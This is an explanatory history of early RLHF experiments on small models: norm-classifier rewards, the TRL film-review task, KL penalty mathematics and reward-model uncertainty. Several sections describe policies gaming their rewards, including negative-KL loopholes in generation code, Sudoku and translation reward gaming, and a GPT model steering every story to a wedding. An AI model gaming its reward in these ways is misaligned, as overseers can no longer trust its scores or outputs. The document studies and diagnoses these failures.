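The middle column gives less support than it seems to for Frazier and colleagues' claim that norms transfer between kinds of story without new labels. Their precision and recall figures imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* sentences had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done as well as the classifier. The equivalent figure for science fiction is about 63%. Other measures in the paper show that the classifier learned something from the comic, but it became reliable only once it had some labels from the new stories.

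The labels favored easy cases. Five people judged each sentence, and the researchers discarded the roughly 40% on which the judges disagreed too much. They also asked the judges whether the behavior would be surprising in its context, which isn't quite the same as whether it was wrong. Frazier and colleagues acknowledged that the comic reflects American values and that the classifier processes each sentence without the ones before it. They also warned that anyone could swap the labels and use a method like OpenAI's to train GPT-2 to write like an internet troll. A few months earlier, the reversed sign in OpenAI's code had accidentally produced a similar result.

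### Teaching GPT-2 to write about better behavior

*Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) used the classifier as a reward. "Non-normative" is the paper's term for text that violates social norms. Frazier was one of the four authors, who presented the work at a text generation conference that December.

They used a policy gradient, the family of methods to which PPO belongs. GPT-2 writes a sentence s, and the classifier's verdict becomes a number u, positive for acceptable behavior and negative for a violation. In its simplest form, the training loss is

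loss = −u · log π(s)

Reducing the loss makes the sentence more probable when u is positive and less probable when u is negative, so the model learns from its bad sentences as well as its good ones.

With this loss alone, the policy could drift into gibberish that satisfied the classifier. According to Branwen, who cited the work in his own write-up, Peng and colleagues combined the loss with ordinary training on science fiction stories. Training a model to predict real sentences should keep its output close to normal English, which was also one effect of OpenAI's KL penalty.

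Peng and colleagues tested the method on five datasets and had paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judge some of the output. According to the human labels, violations fell by 61% on one dataset, 31% on another and 27% on a third. Branwen described this as a halving, which is about right for the best result but overstates the other two. If 40 of every 100 sentences had violated a norm before training, a 61% fall would leave about 16 and a 27% fall about 29.

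The human labels matter because the automated tests used the same classifier that had supplied the reward, so a policy that had learned to exploit the classifier's errors would pass those tests easily. The classifier agreed with people on 81% to 90% of generated sentences, which is good but still leaves many errors to exploit. The human test sets were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A lower rate of violations is also weak evidence that the stories were good, since characters can avoid violating norms by doing very little.

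*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) applied the same classifier to agents that act in text-based environments. In 2022, researchers again used moral judgments of stories as a training signal.

### Why the results differed

How much data a reward model needs depends heavily on what it has to learn. Branwen blamed his project's failure on a shortage of data, but the project that worked used about 2,400 sentences from the comic and the two sets of crowd-labeled stories, a third of the number of pairs he rated by hand. OpenAI had needed only 5,000 comparisons for cheerful fiction.

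Peng and colleagues had a much easier target than Branwen. Most people can tell from one sentence that forgery is wrong, and BERT had already learned a lot about words like "forgery" from ordinary English. GPT-2 also wrote plenty of harmless sentences before fine-tuning, so the method only had to make them more common. Branwen wanted tunes that were better as whole pieces. He could hear which of two tunes was better, but he couldn't say in advance what would make it better, so a small model had to learn that from his choices.

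The source of the reward also affected how much work a failed run created. Branwen had to listen to new tunes after each one, and the more often the policy collapsed, the more of his data described collapsed tunes. A finished classifier can score new samples without more human labeling. The policy can still exploit it, as OpenAI's run without a KL penalty had shown, but the experimenter can establish the classifier's accuracy before policy training starts.

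These projects do not form a controlled comparison, since they also differed in training methods, hardware and what they counted as success. Peng and colleagues considered a 27% reduction a good result, while Branwen wanted an improvement he could hear.

Later work shows that preference training can work on music in ABC notation. For *NotaGen*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 516-million-parameter model, built from GPT-2-style networks, on 1.6 million pieces. The model then wrote about 100 pieces for each of 112 prompts naming a period, a composer and a set of instruments. Another program scored each piece by its similarity to real music of that description. The researchers paired pieces from the top 10% with pieces from the bottom 10% and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones, using a method that needs neither PPO nor a separate reward model. They did this three times.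 In blind comparisons, listeners from music colleges chose the model's pieces more often after preference training than before it, though in a separate test they preferred human compositions.

The paired pieces shared a prompt but not an opening, so shared openings can't be essential. Pairing the highest-scoring pieces with the lowest-scoring ones may serve a similar purpose, because it makes the difference in quality large compared with their other differences. It also helped that a program scored the pieces, so no human ratings were needed. But Wang and colleagues caution that the program may be unreliable on corrupted pieces, so their method works only with a model that already writes reasonable music. By the end of Branwen's project, most of the samples he was collecting were broken.

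## 2020: the TRL library and the film-review task

Branwen had spent much of his project adapting OpenAI's code to music and to smaller hardware. In spring 2020 Leandro von Werra, a machine learning engineer who later joined Hugging Face, released a simpler alternative called TRL, short for Transformer Reinforcement Learning. Its main example used a single graphics card to train the smallest GPT-2 to write favorable film reviews. Researchers were still testing new training methods on versions of that task three years later.

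### What the library provided

TRL worked with Hugging Face's software for loading language models, which many outsiders already used. According to the PyPI page for an early release, *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*, the library supported only GPT-2 and largely followed Ziegler and colleagues' version of PPO.

Von Werra added a "value head" to GPT-2, an extra output layer that produces one number at each token and serves as PPO's value function. The value head shares the rest of the network with the policy, so the user doesn't need memory for another full model.

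The library also included a PPO trainer, which took a query (the text the model starts from), a response (what the model wrote next) and a reward. In the demonstration on PyPI, the query is "This morning I went to the" and the reward is 1.0 whatever GPT-2 writes. Users could replace that reward with a score from a formula, a classifier or a person. They also had to write any special rules themselves, so TRL had no equivalent of the rule about periods that had caused problems for Branwen.

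The early library provided the reinforcement learning part of RLHF but had no tools for collecting human comparisons or training a reward model on them. Von Werra's own examples used a simulated reward from a BERT classifier trained on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labeled positive or negative.

### One training step

Before using PPO, von Werra trained GPT-2 with ordinary next-token prediction for one pass over the IMDB reviews, so the policy and the frozen reference model both started out generating film reviews. Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a later version of the example, gives the full procedure.

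Each step starts with 256 real reviews. The program keeps only the first 2 to 7 tokens of each review, such as "I love John's work". The policy then continues each opening with 4 to 15 tokens sampled from its own probabilities. The different openings also help keep the 256 texts from being identical.

Next, the classifier scores the opening and continuation together, outputting two raw numbers called logits, one for "positive" and one for "negative". A standard formula can turn them into probabilities, but TRL's example uses the positive logit itself as the reward. "This movie was really good!!" gets 2.56 and "this movie was really bad!!" gets −2.73, which correspond to probabilities of being positive of about 99% and 1%. The logit can keep rising when the probability is already close to 100%, so the policy can still get a higher reward by making a favorable review more emphatic.

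The program then runs the policy and the reference model on the same text, computes the KL penalty for each token, and combines it with the classifier's score.

Finally, PPO updates the policy and the value head, going over the batch four times with the clipping limit ε set to 0.2. The program then moves on to new openings. Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a report on the original run, shows that this update took most of the computing time and that generating the text took the next largest share.

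### A worked example of the reward

The program spreads the reward over the tokens. An online tutorial, *PPO*, reproduces TRL's code for this calculation. The reward for token t is

r_t = −β · (log π(y_t) − log ρ(y_t))

where both probabilities take the preceding text into account. The last token also receives the classifier's score.

Suppose the opening is "The acting in this film" and the policy continues with four tokens, "was quite simply superb". The classifier's score for the text is 2.1, and β is 0.2. The second column below shows the difference between the policy's log-probability for each token and the reference model's.

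| Token | Log-probability gap | Probability relative to reference | KL charge | Classifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.5 | 1.65 times | 0.10 | | −0.10 |
| quite | 0.1 | 1.11 times | 0.02 | | −0.02 |
| simply | −0.2 | 0.82 times | −0.04 | | 0.04 |
| superb | 0.8 | 2.23 times | 0.16 | 2.1 | 1.94 |
| Whole continuation | 1.2 | 3.32 times | 0.24 | 2.1 | 1.86 |

The total is the penalized reward from the usual formula, 2.1 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.86. "Simply" gets a small bonus because the policy is less likely to write it than the reference model is. Such bonuses are harmless if the program samples from the policy's unmodified probabilities, but Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that PPO can exploit some text-generation settings to accumulate many of them.

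Almost all the reward arrives at "superb", although the earlier words helped to set it up. PPO uses the value head to share out the credit. Let V_t be its estimate, before token t, of the reward still to come. With the notebook's settings, the advantage of each token is

A_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t + 0.95 · A_{t+1}

where the terms for anything after the last token are zero. If the value head estimates 1.0 at every token, the four advantages are 0.72, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.94. PPO therefore tries to make all four tokens more probable, including "was" and "quite", whose own rewards were negative.

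Later in training, PPO can make the same continuation less probable. Once the policy writes favorable reviews most of the time, the value head might estimate 2.5 at every token. All four advantages would then be negative, and PPO would shift probability from this mildly successful continuation to ones that score higher.

### What the run produced

The original run took about two hours on one Nvidia P6000, a workstation graphics card. According to *GPT2-IMDB-pos*, Hugging Face's page for the resulting model, the run lasted 100 steps of 256 reviews each. That makes 25,600 continuations, a little over 1% of the number in OpenAI's main runs. The page gives three examples, all cut off partway through.

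| Opening | Before PPO | Reward | After PPO | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'd never seen a | heavier, woodier example of Victorian archite… | 3.30 | film of this caliber, and I think it's wonder… | 4.16 |
| I love John's work | but I actually have to write language as in w… | −1.90 | and I hereby recommend this film. I am really… | 4.16 |
| I's a big struggle | to see anyone who acts in that way. by Jim Th… | −1.60 | , but overall I'm happy with the changes even … | 2.65 |

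The trained model's continuations are clearly more favorable and more recognizable as film reviews. But the classifier gave the remark about Victorian architecture a higher reward than the last of the trained model's continuations.

The later notebook compares the two models on 16 openings. PPO raised the mean reward from 0.16 to 1.69 and the median from −0.55 to 2.48. The final mean is probably below the median because a few continuations still scored badly. The sample is small, and the same classifier supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether readers would find the reviews more positive. The notebook also uses a smaller classifier than the original run, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

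The task was easy for PPO. IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a model trained on it should often praise a film without any further training, which gave PPO plenty of good examples to reinforce. The openings and the data used to train the starting model further and to train the classifier all came from IMDB. Review language suited this task, though it had been out of place in the stories of OpenAI's Amazon-trained policy.

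Von Werra took most of the settings from Ziegler and colleagues, including the KL target of 6 nats from their descriptive-fiction task. The film continuations averaged fewer than 10 tokens, compared with 24 in that task, so the same target allowed about two and a half times as much KL divergence per token.

Even so, Hugging Face warns that the policy probably won't have settled at the target by the end of the run, and suggests training for longer or starting with a higher β. Raising β would help only if the policy had moved too far from the reference model. The automatic controller was too slow to correct this because the notebook's settings let it change β by only about 0.5% per step, so 100 steps could raise β from 0.2 to at most about 0.33.

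### Choosing the sentiment with a prompt

The first release on PyPI included only the positive-review example. Von Werra soon added a second notebook, in which the user chooses the sentiment by putting "[negative]", "[neutral]" or "[positive]" before the opening of the review. Its training run was twice as long, at 200 steps and 51,200 continuations.

The reward is z when the control word is "positive", −z when it is "negative" and 4 − 2|z| when it is "neutral", where z is the classifier's positive logit. The neutral reward is highest when z is zero.

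Hugging Face published three sets of samples. Given the opening "I watched this movie when", the trained model continued with "it was released and was awful" when the target sentiment was negative (a reward of 3.13) and "I was younger it was wonderful" when it was positive (4.23). When the target was neutral, it wrote "it was released and it was the first movie I", which sounds neutral enough but received a reward of −1.35.

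The neutral continuation with the highest reward, 0.85, followed the opening "This 1970 hit film has" and began "a bit of Rocket power.783287." The IMDB labels include no neutral category, so the classifier was not trained to recognize neutral reviews. The formula rewards text whose positive logit is near zero, which can include nonsense as well as balanced criticism, so a high reward doesn't guarantee a neutral review. Three samples, all cut short, are too few to show how often nonsense scored well.

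GPT-2 didn't need to process the control word as an instruction, although it resembles one. PPO rewarded different behavior after each of three fixed strings, and three arbitrary codes would probably have worked as well. The training didn't teach GPT-2 to respond correctly to any other word, such as "sarcastic".

### Why other researchers adopted the task

The film-review task avoided most of the obstacles that outsiders faced. It needed no raters or instruction following, because a base model can continue a review. Readers could usually tell whether GPT-2's short continuations were praise or complaint, even when the grammar was poor.

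The experiment was also easy to repeat, because the starting model, classifier and reviews could all be downloaded and the original run's reward curve was public. Someone who had changed the PPO code could train a model in an afternoon and check whether the reward rose in the same way. If it didn't, the code was more likely to be the cause than in Branwen's project, where the ratings, the reward model or the music could also have caused a failure.

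The task also suited comparisons between training methods. trlX, a later library for larger models, used it for PPO, for a method that learns from the existing reviews and their labels, and for ordinary training on only the positive reviews. The last method is an important baseline because, if it works as well as PPO, success on the task isn't evidence that reinforcement learning was necessary.

In 2023, researchers testing direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without PPO, replaced the default models with GPT-2 large and a larger classifier. They did so because the defaults produced low-quality text and somewhat inaccurate rewards, according to the part of their paper reprinted in HackerNoon's *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 for IMDb Sentiment Analysis*.

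### Disagreement, conflicting goals and hidden properties

Replacing raters with a classifier removes human disagreement from the experiment. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time and is under no time pressure, so the task can't reproduce shortcuts like the copying that OpenAI's raters seem to have rewarded. An experimenter could reverse some of the classifier's choices at random to imitate careless rating, but this would poorly imitate a shortcut that many raters share, because random errors tend to average out.

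The task also has only one goal, and even the second notebook uses one target sentiment at a time. People who use an assistant, by contrast, may want it to be helpful, truthful and careful about dangerous requests. When these aims conflict, raters have to decide which matters more, and they may disagree.

Other faults are harder to detect in short continuations. A film-review continuation has at most 15 tokens, which leaves little room for the kind of repetition that ruined Branwen's tunes. A policy could score well without being able to write a coherent paragraph. The classifier was trained to classify sentiment, not to check whether a review makes sense, as its reward for the Victorian architecture remark suggests.

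The task doesn't test whether a review is accurate. An opening such as "This 1970 hit film has" doesn't identify a film, so neither a classifier nor a human rater could check whether the praise that follows is deserved. Praise earns a higher reward even when the original reviewer hated the film, because the program discards the rest of the review before training begins. A policy that praises every film therefore succeeds completely at this task, though the same behavior would be a serious fault in an assistant asked for honest opinions.

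## 2020 to 2022: how small models exploited their rewards

TRL made PPO easy to run, and its users soon reported failed runs. Some failed because the program computed the reward incorrectly, others because the score was too weak for PPO to learn from. By 2022, researchers were also building flawed reward models on purpose to see how small an error could ruin a policy. The resulting text was often similarly repetitive or meaningless, but only some of these failures are evidence about learning from human judgments.

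### A KL penalty that pays the policy

In October 2020 a TRL user was training a model to turn sign-language video into text. The user reported on the project's GitHub page that the KL divergence kept going negative and the model was slowly starting to produce garbage. Von Werra replied that he had seen negative KL twice, and that both times the policy had learned to exploit a loophole in the text-generation code.

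A true KL divergence can't be negative, but PPO only estimates it, by averaging log(π/ρ) over the tokens in the policy's samples. The estimate is sound if those tokens came from the policy's own probabilities. Text-generation software often overrides those probabilities, forbidding some tokens and inserting others. Let q be the probabilities from which the software actually draws. The average of the estimate is then

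E_q[ log(π/ρ) ] = KL(q, ρ) − KL(q, π)

If q equals π, the last term is zero and the result can't be negative. But if the software overrides the policy, the policy can make the last term arbitrarily large by assigning low probability to tokens that the software will choose anyway.

Suppose β is 0.2 and the software forces a token that has a probability of 0.0001 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference model. The reward for that token is

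−0.2 × log(0.0001 / 0.1) = 0.2 × 6.9 = 1.4

Two such tokens earn more than the 2.56 points that the film classifier gave to "This movie was really good!!"

Padding is one source of forced tokens. When a program generates texts in a batch, it pads the shorter ones to match the longest. If the program includes the padding in the KL sum, the policy receives a bonus for making padding improbable. Ten padding tokens at 1.4 points each would add 14 points, far more than the reward for any film review.

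Top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens, creates a similar loophole. If a policy spread its probability almost evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the top 50 would have a combined probability of only about 0.1%. The software scales their probabilities up to total 100% before drawing, so each token in the text still comes from just 50 candidates, even though the policy gives each of them a very low probability.

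Users can also set a minimum length, which blocks the end-of-text token until the text reaches that length. In its 2024 documentation, Hugging Face says the policy can then make the end token very improbable and all the others very probable. But a user who quoted the same FAQ in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* gave the opposite version, in which the end token becomes very probable and the others very improbable.

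The forum version is right. The software never draws the end token while it is forbidden, so only the other tokens' probabilities enter the sum. The policy gets a bonus for making those tokens less likely than the reference model does. Raising their probability, as in the 2024 version, would lower the reward.

For example, suppose the reference model gives a word a 10% chance and the end token almost none. The policy moves 99.9% of its probability to the end token without changing the relative chances of the other tokens. The word's probability under the policy falls to 0.01%, which earns 1.4 points. But the software removes the end token and rescales the remaining probabilities, so it still draws the word 10% of the time. Up to the minimum length, the text is no different from the reference model's, and someone reading the samples would see nothing wrong.

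The exploit is easier to find in the training log, where the total reward climbs while the classifier's average score stays flat and the KL divergence drops below zero. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation lists the score and the total reward as separate entries, so users can compare them. A single text can normally have a negative KL value, but a clearly negative average over a batch is abnormal, and later versions of TRL warn that it may be a precursor of failed training. One user's log in the forum thread *Unstable PPO training* shows a value of −5,529.82, which would add about 1,100 points to the reward at a β of 0.2.

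The fix is to sample from the policy's unmodified probabilities during training, with no minimum length or top-k limit, and to leave padding out of the sum. Von Werra wrote his own generation function for TRL for this reason. The sign-language user traced the negative values to greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token instead of sampling.

This was a software fault that correct settings remove, but it still fits the definition of reward exploitation. It shows that PPO will exploit any part of the reward, including a term the designer added as a safeguard. It provides no evidence about reward models or raters, because the policy could earn the bonus regardless of the reward model's score.

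### Scores that PPO can't learn from

In January 2022 another user reported on GitHub that GPT-2 had begun producing repeated snippets or meaningless text after several rounds of PPO. The user wanted articles about politics and used a classifier's probability as the reward, so a text might score 0.001 or 0.973 but never less than zero. Adjusting the KL coefficient had not helped. The user concluded that rewards need to take both positive and negative values, and that the reference model must first train on related text. Von Werra thought such training wasn't strictly necessary but made PPO more stable, and he couldn't see the point of a reward that was always positive.

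If every score is positive, a simple policy gradient like the one Peng and colleagues used makes whatever the model has just written more probable, whether it is good or bad. PPO mostly avoids this by comparing each result with the value function's estimate. TRL also normalized the advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding 10 to every score should therefore make little difference once the value function has adjusted.

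But rescaling can magnify trivial differences. Advantages of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003 become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, just as 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 would. A GPT-2 that hadn't trained on political news would rarely write any, so most of its scores would be close to zero, and PPO would make full-sized updates in response to noise. That is only a guess about this run, since the user posted no measurements. A simpler possibility is that the user had set β to zero, which frees the policy completely from the reference model. Von Werra had explained how to do this in the same thread five months earlier, and OpenAI had produced its gibberish the same way in 2019.

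The size of the scores also affects how strong the KL penalty is in practice. At a β of 0.2, the gap between 0.001 and 0.973 offsets the penalty for about 5 nats of KL divergence. The film classifier's scores for "really bad" and "really good" were 5.29 points apart, enough to offset the penalty for 26 nats. Multiplying all the scores by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten, so a β copied from another project may be far too high or too low.

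After fixing the negative KL, the sign-language user found that the reward still fell. The reward was BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The model already scored between 90 and 100 on most of its training examples, which left little room for improvement. But it scored no more than about 19 on the validation set, so it had probably memorized much of the training data. The user mapped scores between 80 and 100 onto a scale from −4.5 to 4.5 to imitate the range of TRL's sentiment rewards, but the average reward still fell.

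The change in reward score helps distinguish these failures from reward exploitation. If the score rises while the text gets worse, the policy is exploiting the reward. If the score stays flat or falls, PPO has failed to improve even the flawed target, which is an engineering problem. The user with the politics classifier didn't report how the score changed.

When the reward isn't improving, Hugging Face suggests checking that simple good and bad examples get different scores. It also suggests subtracting the score of the prompt alone if the prompt dominates the result. Otherwise, for example, the praise in the prompt "I love John's work" raises the score of its continuation.

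### Errors a reward model learns from its data

A policy can learn the wrong behavior from a reward model even when the code is correct and the scores are well scaled. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trained small text generators against reward models with known flaws. They traced the flaws to three causes: annotators who mislabel a group of examples in the same way, features that happen to correlate with good labels, and kinds of text missing from the data.

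They demonstrated each cause with Sudoku, because a program can check whether a completed grid is valid. The generator received the first 36 to 80 of a grid's 81 numbers and had to write the rest. It had 43,000 parameters, while the smallest GPT-2 has nearly 3,000 times as many. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid.

| Flaw in the classifier's training data | Classifier's test accuracy | Average reward during training | Valid grids |
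|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of a million grids have the wrong label, and all 500 end in 7 | 99.3% | rose above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number in the last row | 99.9% | about 0.96 | 7% |
| Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | rose above 0.8 | under 10% |

(The second row covers the first 1,500 training steps.)

In the mislabeling test, the classifier accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. Soon about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labeled valid, including the 500 bad ones, got 74.7% right, so reinforcement learning had turned a rare error into the usual output. Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because only about one test grid in 2,000 had the flaw.

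Pang and colleagues stress that errors in just 0.05% of the data caused this failure. Because no correctly labeled grid ended in 7, a final 7 perfectly predicted a "valid" label in the training data. Real raters are seldom so consistent, which makes the figure less alarming than it sounds, but OpenAI's raters seem to have come close when they chose copied summaries.

In the test with repeated numbers, the classifier learned to rely on whether the last row of a Sudoku grid repeated a number. Every valid grid passes this check, but a grid can pass it and still be wrong everywhere else. Of the policy's grids with no repeat in the last row, 93% were invalid, and these invalid grids still earned an average reward of 0.98.

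When all the training grids ended in 1, the classifier had no basis for judging other endings. It accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number.

The researchers found similar behavior in language tasks. For Chinese-to-English translation, they used a dataset of translations with errors marked by experts, and rewarded each token according to how likely it was to be error-free. The experts had marked almost no ellipses as errors, and after training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. BLEU fell from 23.1 to 21.0 at best. In another run, the policy overused "conduct", which was rare in the rated translations and nearly always error-free there. It wrote that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" about the spread of the Zika virus. In a third run, it favored "in accordance with". The researchers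 suspected that banning one such phrase would lead the policy to another, much as Branwen's policy had replaced each penalized repetition with a new one.

One German-to-English translation experiment used BLEURT, a quality score trained on expert ratings, as the reward. The average score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long passages became more repetitive as training went on. BLEURT scored highly repetitive translations of those passages at 42.7 on average and the least repetitive ones at 42.3. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in its training data were highly repetitive, so it had hardly any examples from which to learn to penalize repetition.

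A third language experiment is harder to classify. The researchers trained a 406-million-parameter summarizer to write statements that were faithful to every article in a group, and over 90% of its summaries ended up empty or only one or two tokens long. They attribute this to a gap in their classifier's training data, in which the shortest summary was seven tokens long. But they had not rewarded the summarizer for including any information, and a nearly empty summary contains almost nothing that could be false, so even a perfect judge of faithfulness might have accepted it.

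All these runs included a KL penalty, but for Sudoku, Pang and colleagues chose the β that produced the highest reward from the flawed classifier, a choice that favors exploitation. They say that they wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not measure how easily they do. In the BLEURT experiment, repetition remained a problem even with a stronger penalty. The researchers point out that models trained only to imitate text are often prone to repetition too, as GPT-2 was in Branwen's project.

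They say one effective remedy is to keep collecting human ratings of the policy's latest output and retraining the reward model. They warn, though, that collecting enough ratings may cost too much and that an unrepresentative group of raters would still skew the reward. Fresh ratings should work well when the original data lacked some kind of text or contained a misleading coincidence, but are less likely to help when the raters are consistently wrong. OpenAI's summarizers learned to copy even though raters judged fresh samples throughout training.

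These failures are the most informative of the period about reward exploitation in general, because the researchers knew the cause of each and none came from a software bug. They also show that even a weak policy can find a flaw in its reward. A 43,000-parameter network with no understanding of its classifier found the final 7 by trial and error. More capable policies may do worse. Pang and colleagues cite earlier experiments with traffic control, video games and other simulations in which stronger agents exploited a flawed reward more and achieved less of what the designers wanted.

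### The wedding parties

A policy can also exploit its reward while writing good sentences. The best-known example comes from Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), in which the pseudonymous researcher janus retold an anecdote heard from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Christiano's team at OpenAI had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the opening, the story ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the policy inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

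OpenAI published no samples or measurements, and the anecdote omits the model's size and the strength of its KL penalty. The team had tested only openings from fiction. The anecdote is therefore weak evidence about how often this happens, but the mechanism is easy to understand. A sentiment model may classify weddings as happy with more confidence than other pleasant events. And as with Branwen's tunes, the reward doesn't fall when the model repeats a success.

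janus compared the section break to power-seeking, because it frees the policy from the constraints of the story so far. The KL penalty suggests a simpler explanation. Almost anything can follow a section break in fiction, so a break may be the cheapest way to reach a wedding from an unpromising scene. If the reference model would make that jump once in a thousand stories, making it every time costs 6.9 nats, or 1.4 points at a β of 0.2. A confident sentiment model could easily pay more than that.

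This failure is hard to see in the usual logs. The reward is high, the KL divergence may be moderate, and any single story reads well, so someone has to compare stories from many different openings to notice it. A stronger KL penalty should help, but it applies to each text separately. As Pang and colleagues note of KL-penalized training in general, it can't enforce a requirement on the whole set of outputs, such as a limit of one story in ten containing a wedding.

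The anecdote was a small part of a post about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave nearly identical answers to many questions. janus had blamed RLHF for this, then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train that model. A later reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, had less varied output than models trained with RLHF. Narrow output alone is not a sign of reward exploitation. The wedding parties are a more convincing case because they so closely matched what the reward favored.

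### Uncertainty as a warning

If experimenters could tell which texts a reward model was likely to score wrongly, they could send those texts to human raters or reduce their reward. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested a common way to identify such texts, which is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ.

Disagreement among reward models is useful because it helps distinguish two reasons a prediction can be uncertain. Raters may be split over which of two summaries is better, which more data won't change, or the training data may have included too few similar examples, which more data would help fix. A single model's prediction of a 50% preference could reflect either problem. If ten models all predict 50%, raters are probably split, but if five predict 10% and five predict 90%, the models probably had too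 few similar examples to train on.

Gleave and Irving used small versions of DeepMind's Gopher with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters, about the same range as GPT-2. They copied one pretrained model several times, gave each copy a new final layer with random starting values, and trained each copy on a different random half of OpenAI's published comparisons of summaries.

They first tested whether choosing comparisons on which the copies disagreed could reduce the number of human labels needed. From each random set of 16 comparisons, the program picked the one with the most disagreement and revealed its label, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting 417-million-parameter reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection rules did no better. Earlier researchers had found that a similar method helped on about three quarters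 of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tried.

The selection rule or the data could have caused the problem, so the researchers tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth, then trained groups of copies on labels drawn from those predictions. They could then compare a group's error on every pair with how much its copies disagreed. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 copies and at most 0.36, with 42 copies, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. Larger models did modestly better.

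The group's average predictions were well calibrated. When it predicted a 70% preference for a summary, raters chose that summary about 70% of the time. But calibration does little to show which predictions are wrong for lack of data. Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. They suggested pretraining several models separately, which would have been far too expensive for most outsiders.

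The experiment did not include a policy, so it doesn't directly test whether disagreement would reveal reward exploitation. The copies scored ordinary summaries, and they might disagree much more about the strange text that PPO can produce. The result does show that agreement among copies that take little compute to make is a poor reason to trust a score.

Later results are more encouraging. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* that predictions with low uncertainty were far more reliable and led to better-trained policies. The comparisons in *RewardUQ* (2026) suggest that the reward model's size and starting point matter more than the method of estimating uncertainty, which fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion about their shared starting model.

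Even a good measure of disagreement would catch only some of the flaws in the Sudoku experiments. Copies trained only on grids ending in 1 might well disagree about a grid ending in 5. But if each copy trained on a random half of the mislabeled data, that half would still include about 250 bad grids ending in 7, all labeled valid. The copies would probably all learn the same false rule and agree with one another while the policy exploited it.

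## 2020 to 2022: explaining what the KL penalty does

OpenAI's work in 2019 had shown that a policy trained without a KL penalty can end up producing gibberish, but not why this happens or whether a better reward would prevent it. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers connected with Naver Labs Europe and the University of Sussex worked on both questions, partly with mathematics and partly by counting how often GPT-2 repeated itself. A program can count repeats without judging quality, so GPT-2's weakness mattered less here than in most safety research.

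### The best policy under the penalty

For a given prompt x, PPO with a KL penalty tries to maximize

J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, ρ)

where E_π is the average over continuations y sampled from the policy. Ziegler and colleagues stated, without a derivation, that the best policy has the form

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy under the KL penalty is the reference model with each continuation's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then divided by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to 1.

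Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, gave a short proof. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

If this replaces r in the objective, the terms in ρ cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term is constant because Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as minimizing the policy's divergence from π*, whereas the penalty itself measures its divergence from the starting model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that researchers who treat control as statistical inference already knew this result. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, relies on the same expression for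 r.

Suppose the reference model can finish "The film was" with one of three words. The last three columns show the best policy for three values of β.

| Word | Reference model | Reward | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 70% | 0 | 64% | 35% | 0.03% |
| good | 20% | 1 | 22% | 27% | 1.3% |
| superb | 10% | 2 | 14% | 37% | 98.6% |

At β = 1, the best policy scores 0.68 on the penalized objective, and the untrained model scores 0.40. A policy that always writes "superb" scores −0.30, because its reward is 2 and its penalty is log 10, or about 2.30.

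OpenAI had used the formula to estimate how far PPO fell short of the best policy, by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β). This method is practical only when the best policy is close to the reference model. At the KL divergence of 10 nats that OpenAI allowed for cheerful fiction, a sample of ordinary size would contain hardly any of the texts that the best policy would usually produce.

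### Why the reward alone destroys variety

Without the penalty, the objective is the average reward. An average can't exceed the highest score, and it reaches that score only if the policy puts all its probability on top-scoring texts. In the example, the best policy always writes "superb".

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward exploitation. A better reward model would not have solved the problem, because even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would write only the highest-scoring text. They concede that a single best output may be enough for translation or summarization, but argue that the full set of probabilities is still useful there, for example as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

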